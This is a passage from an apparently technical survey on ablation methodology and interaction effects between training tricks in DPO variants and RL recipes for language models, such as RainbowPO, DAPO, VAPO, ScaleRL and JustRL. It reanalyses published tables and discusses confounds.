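Zhao and colleagues published all three ablations for variants of DPO in 2024. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model released that year. The model wrote five answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public set of about 64,000 prompts. A reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Most runs made three passes over the pairs. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, the model's length-controlled win rate was 22.92% before this training and 41.88% after ordinary DPO. The model and benchmark are dated, so the scores are useful mainly for calculating interactions.

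One of the tricks, reference mixing, was the group's own. It blends DPO's reference policy with SimPO's constant margin, in this case a quarter of the first and three quarters of the second. The win rates with and without length normalization were:

| | Without length normalization | With length normalization |
|---|---|---|
| **Without mixing** | 41.88 | 44.27 |
| **With mixing** | 40.18 | 47.45 |

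The interaction is 47.45 − 44.27 − 40.18 + 41.88 = +4.88 points. Mixing lowers plain DPO's score by 1.70 points and raises length-normalized DPO's score by 3.18. Because the effect changes sign, no change of scale could make these four scores additive.

Rejection sampling interacted negatively with length normalization. Rejection sampling generates many answers per prompt, keeps each with a probability that rises with its reward rank, and pairs the best and worst of those it keeps. By itself it raised DPO's score from 41.88 to 42.87. Length normalization alone scored 44.27, but the two together scored 43.22. If their separate gains had added up, the combination would have scored 45.26, so the interaction is −2.04.

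These results prompted the group's remark that the components are "not empirically independent". The group also observed that some combinations reach "1 + 1 > 2", and said it had no mathematical explanation for this.

The choice of baseline matters in practice because the preference-tuning code from Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, uses a length-normalized loss by default. Reference mixing looks like a clear improvement over that default, as the right-hand column of the table shows, but someone who tested it against the original DPO loss would probably discard it.

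### Credit for the same trick in three ablations

The full recipe, which the group named RainbowPO, scored 51.66. Besides length normalization and reference mixing it includes contextual scaling, which multiplies the log-ratio gap of each pair by a factor that is larger when the reference model is more certain about the next token. It also includes a change to the learning rate warm-up, the opening phase of a run in which the learning rate rises from zero. The three ablations credit the three named tricks as follows:

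| Trick | Add-one | Cumulative | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.39 | +2.39 | +5.98 |
| Reference mixing | −1.70 | +3.18 | +1.14 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.74 | +3.14 | +3.14 |

The gains from adding each trick alone to the baseline sum to −0.05 points, while the full recipe gained 9.78 points over the baseline. Screening the tricks one at a time and keeping only those that helped would have eliminated two of the three.

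Two pairs of entries in the table are identical because they come from the same runs. The first step of any cumulative ablation is an add-one comparison, and the last step is a leave-one-out comparison. The two +3.14 entries for contextual scaling are therefore the same measurement, not independent evidence.

The published runs also happen to contain a second path to the full recipe. The group's order was length normalization, mixing, warm-up, contextual scaling. The scores for length normalization with contextual scaling (45.92) and for the full recipe without mixing (50.52) make it possible to add contextual scaling second and mixing last:

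| Trick | Published order | Alternative order |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.39 | +2.39 |
| Reference mixing | +3.18 | +1.14 |
| Warm-up | +1.07 | +4.60 |
| Contextual scaling | +3.14 | +1.65 |
| **Total** | **+9.78** | **+9.78** |

Mixing is the most valuable trick and the warm-up the least valuable in the published order, but they swap places in the alternative order. Neither order is more correct than the other, so some researchers average a trick's gain over all orders.

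### How far to trust the RainbowPO contrasts

An interaction calculated from four runs is reliable only if each run is well tuned. Zhao and colleagues used a greedy search. When they added a trick, they tuned the settings they expected to matter most and carried the rest forward. This saves a lot of computing but favours combinations on the path they followed. For example, the run with mixing alone used the same blend and the same margin, 0.1, as the run with mixing and length normalization, although $\beta$ was 0.01 in the first and 10 in the second. If the margin enters the loss in the same way in both runs, its constant part is 7.5 nats over a whole answer in the first. In the second it is 0.0075 nats per token, or 1.5 nats for an answer of 200 tokens, which would make the margin about five times as large without length normalization for answers of that length.

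The interaction formula subtracts single-trick scores, so a badly tuned single-trick run makes synergy look larger. If better settings had raised the score for mixing alone even just to the baseline, the interaction would have been +3.18 instead of +4.88. A badly tuned baseline makes synergy look smaller, because the baseline score is added.

The warm-up is a second complication, because the baseline warmed up over the first 10% of steps and the full recipe over 150 steps. The add-one and leave-one-out columns therefore belong to different cubes. The interactions of +4.88 and −2.04 are unaffected, because all the runs behind them used the 10% setting. Judging by the listed settings, the group's further-tuned DPO, which scored 43.65, differs from the baseline only in the warm-up. Measured from that run, the full recipe gains 8.01 points instead of 9.78.

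Scores with the new warm-up were 1.77 points higher on plain DPO, 1.07 higher with length normalization and mixing, and 4.60 higher with length normalization and contextual scaling. If the warm-up caused these differences, it interacts strongly with the other changes. But three passes over 64,000 pairs in batches of 128, a common size, take 1,500 steps, and 10% of that is 150. If the batches were about that large, the two warm-up settings were nearly the same, and the differences are mostly noise between runs.

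The judge matters at least as much. Zhao's group scored every model with two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B, and reported both the raw win rate and the length-controlled one. These are the interactions with length normalization on all four metrics:

| Trick | GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | GPT-4 Turbo, raw | Llama-3-70B, length-controlled | Llama-3-70B, raw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
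| Reference mixing | +4.88 | +4.56 | −2.35 | −0.86 | +1.56 |
| Contextual scaling | +2.39 | +0.84 | −1.77 | −0.68 | +0.20 |
| Margin | −1.32 | +1.45 | −1.61 | +2.39 | +0.23 |
| Rejection sampling | −2.04 | −0.62 | −1.42 | +0.02 | −1.02 |

The synergy between mixing and length normalization appears only when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge. With Llama-3-70B, the interaction is negative, and removing mixing from the full recipe slightly raises both scores. The two judges' reported agreement with human raters is nearly the same, at 68.5% and 67.5%, so it is hard to dismiss either. The negative interaction with rejection sampling is smaller but more consistent, and is probably the more reliable of the two findings. The average column adds little confidence because all four metrics are computed on the same trained models, so chance variation in training affects all of them.

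The full recipe's advantage over SimPO also depends on the number of passes over the data. After one pass, SimPO scored 47.96 and the full recipe 48.08, so the group would have found almost no benefit if it had stopped there. After three passes, SimPO scored 48.40 and the full recipe 51.66.

### A cumulative ablation of preference data

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, applied a cumulative ablation to the data instead of the loss. They trained an 8-billion-parameter SFT model from the Tulu 3 family with ordinary DPO on 14,000 pairs. They kept the hyperparameters fixed and changed only how they built the pairs. The scores are averages over five benchmarks:

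| Change to the data | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None: a judge model scores two answers side by side | 40.37 | |
| The judge scores each answer on its own, from 0 to 9 | 42.15 | +1.78 |
| Pairs have a score gap of 2 or 3 | 42.60 | +0.45 |
| Both answers have high scores | 43.96 | +1.36 |
| Pairs mix the model's own answers with other models' | 44.61 | +0.65 |
| Prompts are those whose answers get similar scores | 45.68 | +1.07 |

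He and colleagues conclude from the total gain of +5.3 that each component "independently contributes to alignment performance while synergizing for compounded gains". The table cannot support either half of that claim, because each change was added on top of the earlier ones, and the gains therefore sum to the total however the changes interact. The five changes can be added in 120 orders and form 32 combinations, but the team ran only one order, which covers six combinations.

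At least two of the changes, the prompt filter and the gap rule, overlap. In the team's separate test of prompt selection, a prompt qualified if the scores of five answers had a variance of at most 1.5. If the highest and lowest of five scores are at least 4 points apart, the variance is at least 1.6, so the filter excludes every pair among those five answers with a gap of 4 or more. Those pairs do the most harm. In another separate test, gaps of 2 or 3 beat larger gaps by 5.42 points on average, but beat gaps of 1 by only 1.29. If the prompt filter had come before the gap rule, some of the improvement attributed to the gap rule would probably have been attributed to the filter.

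The team repeated its separate tests with a second judge model and with a second set of prompts, and mostly got the same winners. This is decent evidence for the individual choices, but it doesn't show how to divide the 5.3 points among them.

A side experiment in *AIR* gives better evidence of an interaction, in this case between two kinds of data. In the mixed pairs, one answer comes from the model itself and the other from a different model, and either can be the preferred one. When the model's own answer was always preferred, the average on three benchmarks was 23.37. When it was always rejected, the average was 15.88, slightly below the SFT model's 16.87 before preference tuning. Training on both kinds of pair together gave an average of 29.39. The team's explanation is that when the source of an answer always predicts its label, the model can learn superficial marks of the source instead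 of quality. The one-sided sets also paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, so unusually wide score gaps may account for part of their lower averages.

### DPO with and without written reasoning

Two tricks have only four combinations, so four runs cover them all. In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ten open models (6.7 to 15 billion parameters) in all four combinations of chain-of-thought data and DPO, each used or left out. The task was text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question into a database query. The training data for this task usually contain only the correct query, so for half of the runs the team had GPT-4o-mini write a chain of thought for each example, meaning step-by-step reasoning that leads to the query. Each model first went through SFT. For DPO, the team then sampled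 16 outputs per training question, ran the queries on the database to see which were right, and paired right outputs with wrong ones.

The measure is the share of test questions for which the query returns the correct result. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most probable next token, the averages over the ten models are:

| | SFT only | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| **Queries only** | 58.82 | 58.64 |
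| **With chain of thought** | 58.95 | 61.53 |

An add-one ablation starts from the top left corner, with neither DPO nor the reasoning. It would show that DPO lowers the score by 0.18 points and the reasoning raises it by 0.13, so a researcher would adopt neither. A leave-one-out ablation starts from the bottom right corner, with both, and would show that removing DPO lowers the score by 2.58 points and removing the reasoning lowers it by 2.89. The interaction is +2.76 points.

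DPO made six of the ten models worse without the reasoning but improved all ten with it, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. The interaction is positive for every model (+1.0 to +4.4), which is much firmer evidence of synergy than the single set of runs behind reference mixing. Its size depends somewhat on how the models generate their answers. When Liu and colleagues sampled at random instead of decoding greedily, DPO gained about one point even without the reasoning, and the average interaction fell to +1.9. With a majority vote over 16 samples, the average was +1.6.

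Poor tuning is a less likely explanation here than in the RainbowPO runs. The team tried three values of $\beta$ on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Across these values, DPO changed accuracy by −1.2 to +0.2 points without the reasoning and by +4.2 to +4.5 points with it. Adding an SFT term and using a different preference loss each gained at most 1.2 points over SFT when the data contained only queries.

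Two measurements from the same model may help explain the mechanism. After DPO on bare queries, the share of its queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. As training went on, the implicit reward the model assigned to its own outputs kept rising while their accuracy fell. After DPO on queries with the reasoning included, the share that would not run fell from 7.6% to 5.1%, and the implicit reward levelled off when accuracy did.

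The rows of the table differ in the amount of SFT data as well as its style, so the comparison is still confounded. GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 solutions for each training question, so the SFT data with reasoning contained about 151,000 examples, compared with 9,428 without it. Both rows used a similar number of preference pairs, roughly 1,500 to 2,500.

The team also replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and again trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the results. On bare queries, this model scored 58.8 after SFT and 59.0 after DPO.

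| Writer of the reasoning | SFT only | SFT and DPO | Interaction | Gain over SFT on bare queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.9 | 59.1 | +18.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 54.3 | 60.6 | +6.1 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.4 | 61.9 | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 59.3 | 62.5 | +3.0 | +3.7 |

The combination with the largest interaction also produced the worst final model. SFT on reasoning written by the smallest model badly hurt performance, and DPO then reversed the damage. The formula counts this recovery as synergy, even though the two steps together gained only 0.3 points. Choosing a recipe therefore requires the combination's score as well as the interaction.

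## Adding to and removing from reinforcement learning recipes

A long RL run takes far more compute than a round of preference tuning, so RL researchers rarely test every combination of tricks. Instead, they add tricks to a weak baseline or remove them from a strong recipe, and these two methods often give different estimates of the same trick's effect.

### Rainbow and its re-examinations

The best-known early example predates RL for language models. The Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned to play Atari video games by predicting the future reward of each possible move, and trained on a memory of its last million moves. By 2017, researchers had published many improvements to it. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil et al., 2017) combined six of them in one agent, then removed them one at a time and compared the results on 57 games.

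| Trick | What it changes | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized replay | Trains more often on moves the network predicted badly | Large drop |
| Multi-step learning | Counts several real rewards before relying on a prediction | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | Predicts the whole spread of future reward, not just the average | Next largest drop |
| Noisy nets | Adds learned noise so that the agent explores | Worse overall, slightly better in some games |
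| Dueling network | Estimates the value of a situation separately from each move | No significant difference |
| Double Q-learning | Corrects a bias toward overestimating rewards | Little difference |

Adding double Q-learning to DQN raised the median score from 79% to 117%, on a scale where 0% is a random player and 100% is a human expert. But Hessel and colleagues suspected that distributional learning had made it redundant. Their distributional agent could only predict total rewards between −10 and +10, and the true totals were often above 10, so the agent underestimated them. This may have cancelled the overestimation that double Q-learning corrects. They expected double Q-learning to matter more if the range were wider.

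The published scores suggest that the tricks overlap more generally. Noisy nets add 39 points to DQN's median score, distributional learning adds 85, and double Q-learning adds 38. Prioritized replay adds 23 points to an agent that already has double Q-learning, and the dueling network adds 34. If these gains were additive, they would total 219 points and raise DQN's median from 79% to 298%, even without multi-step learning. Rainbow, which combines these five tricks with multi-step learning, scored 223%. The comparison is rough because several of the scores come from other papers and medians over games need not add.

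Obando-Ceron and Castro (*Revisiting Rainbow*, 2020) estimated that the evidence for Rainbow took about 34,200 GPU-hours, assuming five runs of each game. By the same arithmetic, testing all 64 combinations of its six tricks would take about 2.2 million. They switched to much smaller games, which let them run both add-one and leave-one-out ablations, with 10 or 100 runs of each agent. The full combination was still the best overall, but adding distributional learning to DQN sometimes hurt performance, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes helped. Plain DQN with mean squared error instead of its usual loss sometimes beat the full Rainbow agent on these games, so part of Rainbow's advantage there came from a weak baseline.

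In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) changed the size of the replay memory, which most researchers had left alone, from one million moves to ten million. A simplified Rainbow improved by a median of 28.7% across 14 Atari games, but DQN improved by only 0.1%, so anyone who had tested the larger memory on DQN alone would have rejected it. The team traced this interaction to multi-step learning.

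A trick can have a large leave-one-out effect without producing the full recipe's gain by itself. The most important part of *Beyond the Rainbow*, a later agent, is a different image-processing network called Impala. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) reports that adding this network to the original Rainbow gives a score of 6.3 on a set of five games, compared with 7.7 for the full agent.

### The cumulative table in DAPO

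In RL for language models, the DAPO team published a cumulative ablation that starts from plain GRPO. The model is Qwen2.5-32B, and the scores are percentages on the 2024 AIME problems, averaged over 32 attempts at each:

| Recipe | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + Overlong filtering | 36 | +6 |
| + Higher upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| + Soft overlong punishment | 41 | +3 |
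| + Averaging the loss over tokens | 42 | +1 |
| + Dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

**Overlong filtering** excludes answers that hit the length limit from the loss. By default, these answers are penalized even if their reasoning up to that point is sound. The 6-point gain is relative to a baseline that applies this penalty and has no other protection against penalizing sound reasoning.

Raising the clipping limit added 2 points before dynamic sampling was introduced. Both tricks should leave fewer groups in the batch whose answers are all right or all wrong, so raising the limit might have added less if dynamic sampling had come first.

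**Soft overlong punishment** subtracts a penalty that grows from 0 to 1 over the last 4,096 tokens before the length limit. It targets the same long answers as overlong filtering, so the order in which they are added probably determines which gets more credit.

**Averaging over tokens** strengthens the penalty on each token of a long, bad answer. The soft punishment, added in an earlier row, already discourages the longest answers, so there is less left to correct. *DAPO* recommends the change mainly because it makes training more stable.

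**Dynamic sampling** discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and refills the batch. The share of questions the model always gets right rises during training, so the filter discards more all-correct groups in a recipe that learns well. But all-wrong groups are probably more common in a weak recipe, so it is hard to predict the effect of adding this trick first, at the top of the table. The team reported that, in a separate test on a baseline setting, dynamic sampling reached the same performance in fewer steps.

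The table's plus signs are also misleading, because the score of 50 doesn't come from all five tricks together. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for DAPO in the training software the team used, explains that most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because it overlaps with the soft punishment. The table's 6 points for filtering are therefore not part of the final recipe's gain.

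The same documentation lists later runs of the last three recipes:

| Recipe | Original score | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Before averaging over tokens | 41 | 44 |
| + Averaging over tokens | 42 (+1) | 50 (+6) |
| + Dynamic sampling | 50 (+8) | 52 (+2) |

The two tricks together gain 9 points in the original and 8 in the re-run, but a different trick accounts for most of the gain each time. The tricks were added in the same order, so order can't explain the change. Sampling noise explains some of it, because with 32 attempts at 30 problems, each score has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, before any variation between training runs. One trick's original gain of 1 point is therefore too small to rank it. The first re-run also used different GPUs and an older version of the software that generates answers.

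### Two of DAPO's tricks in a leave-one-out table

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, started from the same model and used the same test, but trained with PPO, whose second network is called the value network. Their recipe raised plain PPO from 5 to 60 with seven changes, and they removed each in turn:

| Change removed | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training the value network before RL starts | 11 | −49 |
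| Separate advantage calculations for the policy and the value network | 33 | −27 |
| Adapting the advantage calculation to answer length | 45 | −15 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46 | −14 |
| Averaging the loss over tokens | 53 | −7 |
| Extra imitation loss on correct answers | 54 | −6 |
| Several answers per question instead of one | 55 | −5 |

The losses from removing each of the seven changes sum to 123 points, although the whole recipe gained only 55. Most of the excess comes from the value network. Without its early training, the model collapses to short answers with no reasoning, and the other six changes add almost nothing. The loss measured for each of those six therefore includes points that also depend on the value network. Using ratios of scores reduces the excess but does not remove it. The seven ratios multiply to about 24, while the actual improvement is a factor of 12.

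An excess like this would prove synergy if there were only two tricks, but with seven it only makes synergy likely. Add-one runs would be needed to show that the combination beats the sum of the separate gains, as Yue and colleagues say it does.

The higher clipping limit raises the score by 14 points here and by 2 in DAPO's table. Both recipes use limits of 0.2 and 0.28 and make 16 updates per batch, so the difference probably comes from the rest of the recipe or from noise. Averaging over tokens raises the score by 7 points here and by 1 in DAPO's table, but the re-run gave 6, so the original DAPO figure may have been low by chance.

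### Ceiling and efficiency in ScaleRL

A single score at the end of training can't distinguish a trick that makes a model learn faster from one that lets it learn more. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated the two in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted each training run with an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

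$R_C$ is the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems after $C$ GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the starting value. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For the team's final recipe, ScaleRL, the fit gives $A=0.61$, $B=1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}542$. On that curve, the model has made about 70% of its total gain after 4,000 GPU-hours and 97% after 16,000.

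The team first changed a baseline one part at a time, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model. The baseline was GRPO without the KL penalty and with DAPO's unequal clipping limits. They then combined the best options into ScaleRL and reverted one part at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Three repeated runs of ScaleRL gave an error margin of ±0.02 on $A$. The results for five of the parts were:

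| Part | Added to the baseline | Removed from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit precision in the output layer | $A$ rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | $A$ within the margin |
| CISPO loss instead of DAPO's | $A$ rises by a large amount | $A$ within the margin, $B$ falls from 2.01 to 1.77 |
| Leaving uniform groups out of the batch | $A$ rises | $A$ within the margin |
| Averaging the loss over all tokens for a question | Highest $A$ of three options | $A$ within the margin |
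| Normalizing advantages over the whole batch | Little difference | $A$ within the margin |

Using higher precision in the output layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into token probabilities, reduces the mismatch between the probabilities computed by the generation and training software. CISPO caps the ratio between these probabilities but still trains on every token, whereas tokens clipped by DAPO's loss contribute no gradient.

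Subtracting the precision change's add-one effect from its leave-one-out effect gives a sum of roughly −0.09 for its interactions with the rest of the recipe. The two are clearly substitutes, since higher precision alone raises the baseline to the same fitted ceiling as the full recipe, and the rest of the recipe reaches that ceiling without higher precision. Larger batches or longer answers raised the ceiling to 0.645, so it isn't a hard limit of the model.

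The baseline's ceiling of 0.52 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from a run that could not have continued to that point. The run became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers were hitting the length limit. With the precision change alone, training remained usable for about 6,000 GPU-hours, so some of the benefit was stability.

The efficiency figures come from a second fit, in which Khatri and colleagues fixed $A$ at its average across all the runs so that differences would show up in $B$. If $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the same in both runs, a fall in $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77 means that the model needs about 16% more compute to make 90% of its gain. Avoiding that extra compute would be worthwhile in a large run, but it is a much smaller benefit than the loss function gave when added to the baseline.

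### The case for keeping parts that look redundant

Khatri's group argues that developers should keep these parts anyway, because a part that is redundant in one setting can be decisive in another. They repeated the precision test on Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. The recipe did better there with the 32-bit output layer than without it. For the loss, they cite sensitivity to settings. Changing the upper clipping limit moved the performance ceiling reached with DAPO's loss, while CISPO performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8.

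Another reason for caution is that the team didn't report an ablation that removed both the precision change and CISPO. If the two are substitutes, each may look harmless to remove only because the other is still in place, as with tricks A and B in the invented benchmark.

The evidence for the other parts is weaker. The team repeated only the precision leave-one-out test on the larger model. On the 8-billion-parameter model, ScaleRL had the highest $B$, but the appendix describes seven reverted versions, so ScaleRL would come first one time in eight even if all eight recipes were equally efficient. The team also had difficulty estimating an error margin for $B$. When they varied the number of answers per question from 8 to 32, the fitted $B$ ranged from 1.92 to 2.44, yet they described the curves as essentially unchanged. Those fits let $A$ vary too, which exaggerates the spread in $B$, but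 a gap of 0.24 between two single runs is still hard to interpret.

The argument that a trick might matter elsewhere applies to every trick, so it isn't enough by itself to justify keeping one. The precision change has the most convincing case because it is simple and helped in two of the three settings where the team tested it. CISPO has a reasonable case because it needs less tuning. Batch-level normalization made little difference in either type of ablation, so a developer could probably decide whether to use it based on convenience.

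### Numerical precision as a substitute for loss corrections

The usual fix for disagreement between the generating and training software is a correction in the loss. Let $\pi_{\text{train}}$ and $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ be the probabilities that the two programs assign to the same token with the same weights. Truncated importance sampling multiplies the token's gradient by

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{gen}}},\,C\right)$$

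where $C$ is a cap, normally above 1, that keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating. If the programs agree exactly, the ratio is 1 and the correction does nothing. Anything that removes the disagreement at its source is therefore a substitute for the correction.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the number format from BF16 to FP16. Most language model training uses BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a very wide range of values but rounds them coarsely. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.0010 in FP16, an older 16-bit format, so FP16's rounding is eight times finer.

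Small rounding errors matter because they accumulate over an answer. If rounding shifts each token's log probability by a random amount of about 0.01, the total shift over 10,000 tokens is typically about 1, which changes the probability ratio for the whole answer by a factor of 2.7. If the errors are one-eighth as large, the factor is about 1.13.

Qi and colleagues report that FP16 effectively eliminated the disagreement and made training more stable with GRPO, with plain policy gradients and with losses that already contained a correction. It also made the corrections unnecessary, and they estimate that existing corrections add about 25% to the computation needed for training. Finer rounding didn't improve the model by itself, only in combination with RL training. Before RL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.9 on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9 in FP16 and 28.4 in 32-bit precision.

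Their paper also describes a 32-bit output layer as insufficient to prevent collapse, citing earlier work. This fits the ScaleRL baseline, where the same change delayed instability but did not remove it, because the rest of the network still rounds coarsely. FP16's largest value is about 66,000, and it rounds very small gradients to zero, so training needs loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large number before computing the gradients and then divides the gradients by the same number. A developer who switches to FP16 therefore removes one trick but has to add loss scaling, which standard training software already includes.

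*FP8-RL* (2026) lists several other methods that address the same fault: masking unreliable tokens, replaying the generator's choice of experts during training, and matching the two programs' calculations bit for bit. Papers that test one of these against an uncorrected BF16 baseline may each report a large gain, but combining them all would probably gain little more than using the best one alone. The Olmo 3 recipe includes a loss correction of this kind, and its value also depends on how much the two programs still disagree under the chosen number format.

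### JustRL and two additions that did harm

If many tricks repair faults that other choices create, a simpler recipe might not need them. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model using plain GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit, fixed settings throughout and no KL penalty. The model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.1% for ProRL-V2, which used nine training stages and about twice the compute. Lite PPO used two tricks and outscored DAPO, which also suggests that short recipes can compete.

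The team then added two common tricks to the recipe and trained each version for more than 3,000 steps. The overlong penalty was the one from DAPO. The other trick was a more lenient verifier, a program that accepts correct answers which the original, stricter checker would reject because of their format. The scores on AIME 2024 were:

| | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| **No overlong penalty** | 55 | Not run |
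| **Overlong penalty** | 50 | 45 |

The length penalty gained 3 points in DAPO's table but lost 5 here, probably because this model had no length problem to fix. Without any penalty, its answers shortened from about 8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000 within the first 1,000 steps. With the penalty, entropy, which measures the variety of the model's word choices, collapsed to 0.5–0.6, compared with 1.2–1.4 in the original recipe. The two studies also used different starting models and length limits, so we can't attribute the opposite results to any one part of the recipe.

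The scores separated only after about 2,000 steps, so both additions would have looked harmless in a shorter ablation. The gaps are larger than sampling noise on the test, but the team does not report repeated runs. The original recipe also scored 52.6 in the final evaluation instead of 55, which suggests the choice of checkpoint and scoring method can change a score by a couple of points.

The interaction can't be computed, because the team never ran the lenient verifier alone. If its score would have been $v$, the interaction is 45 − 50 − $v$ + 55, or 50 − $v$:

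| Lenient verifier alone | Interaction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | −5 | Harmless alone, harmful with the penalty |
| 50 | 0 | The two losses add |
| 45 | +5 | Once the verifier is lenient, the penalty does no further harm |

He, Qu and colleagues offer two explanations for the verifier's effect. A stricter verifier may give a more informative range of rewards, or it may push the model to work more precisely. Both explanations assume that the lenient verifier is harmful by itself, which is true in only two of the three cases. The missing experiment would have taken about ten days on 32 GPUs at the speed of their main run.

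## Testing many tricks in one codebase

JustRL and DAPO reported different conclusions about the length penalty, but they also used different models and length limits. Re-running published tricks in a single codebase removes many such differences and lets researchers vary the model or the data on purpose. These single-codebase studies mostly measure the interaction between a trick and its setting. The usual interaction formula still applies, with "aligned model instead of base model" in place of trick B. Few of these studies test two tricks separately and together, so they provide less evidence about how tricks affect each other.

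### RL tricks on Qwen3 models

*Tricks or Traps?*, by Liu and colleagues (August 2025), is the widest re-test of RL tricks. The team started from four models, the base (pretrained only) and aligned versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used three training sets of 5,000 mathematics problems each. The easy set came from grade-school problems and the lowest level of a competition benchmark. The medium set was the easiest part of a larger collection, DeepMath, and the hard set was weighted toward DeepMath's difficult problems. The common baseline was PPO's clipped loss without a value network or a KL penalty, and the team measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

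| Trick | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the standard deviation from the advantage | Easy data | Hard data, where it made little difference |
| Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation instead of the group's | Both base models, on easy and hard data | Not tested on aligned models |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Aligned models | Base models, where it did little or lowered accuracy |
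| Averaging the loss over tokens | 8B base model | 8B aligned model, where averaging within each answer usually did better |
| Overlong filtering | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 20,000 tokens, where most of the benefit disappeared |

Loss averaging shows the clearest interaction, because its effect changes sign between the base and the aligned model. Effect sizes are harder to judge, because the team reports most of these results as learning curves. The aligned models also had little left to gain, since RL raised their accuracy by only about 2%.

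The standard deviation result depends on how well the model does on the data. On the easy set, the model soon answered almost everything correctly, so the rewards became nearly identical and dividing by their small standard deviation inflated the gradients. Rewards on the hard set stayed mixed. The hard set would presumably be easy for a stronger model, so difficulty depends on the model as well as the problems. The test normalized advantages over the whole batch, so it is only indirect evidence about GRPO, which normalizes within each group.

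The finding that a higher clipping limit doesn't help base models conflicts with DAPO and VAPO, which both started from a base model and benefited from a higher limit. Liu and colleagues suggest that their base models explore too little to benefit, since they rarely reached the limit (the clipping rate was about 0.003). The number of updates per batch may also matter. Their configuration appears to use all 1,024 answers of a batch in one update, while DAPO and VAPO make 16 updates per batch, which lets the probability ratios drift further. But the aligned models did respond to the limit under the same configuration, so the number of updates is at most part of the explanation.

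Among aligned models, the 4B version kept improving as the limit rose from 0.2 to 0.32, and the 8B version did best at 0.28. The team calls the first pattern an apparent "scaling law", but a few values on one model are too little evidence for that term.

The effect of overlong filtering depends on which answers hit the length limit. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, many of them contain sound reasoning that was cut off. With a limit of 20,000, more of them are repetitive text that never ends, so there is less useful reasoning for the filter to protect.

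### Lite PPO

The team picked the two tricks that had worked best on base models in these separate tests: normalizing advantages with the group's mean and the batch's standard deviation, and averaging the loss over tokens. They added both to the plain PPO loss and called the result Lite PPO. It scored higher than GRPO and DAPO on the 4B and 8B base models. On the 4B model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed, while Lite PPO kept improving.

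This is good evidence that a short recipe can compete with a long one, but it doesn't show that the two tricks' effects add up, because the comparison doesn't cover all four combinations. Lite PPO uses both tricks, and GRPO roughly represents using neither. DAPO is close to using token averaging alone, because it averages over tokens and divides by the group's standard deviation, but it also includes three other tricks.

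Lite PPO and DAPO both average the loss over tokens, so that can't explain Lite PPO's lead. The lead could come from dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation, or from leaving out tricks that hurt performance on these models, such as the higher clipping limit. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the lead on the 8B model to leaving out overlong filtering.

The listed configuration also contains a single random seed, 42. The shaded bands around the learning curves show how much accuracy fluctuates within a run, not how much it would differ between runs. Large effects, such as a collapse, would probably recur with other seeds, but the finer rankings need repeated runs to confirm them. ScaleRL, which used much longer runs, found little difference between ways of normalizing the advantage, which is another reason not to overstate the importance of that choice.

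### Disagreements over the parts of GRPO

Several 2026 studies that remove parts of GRPO reach seemingly contradictory conclusions, but most of the contradictions shrink when the studies' setups are compared.

*Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella et al., 2026) removed both clipping and the probability ratio from GRPO but kept a small KL penalty. It tested this simpler loss on three instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 1,800 grade-school problems. The simpler loss beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons and tied in one. Even if the comparisons were independent, two equally good methods would produce a split at least that lopsided about 17% of the time, so "no worse" is a fairer reading than "better".

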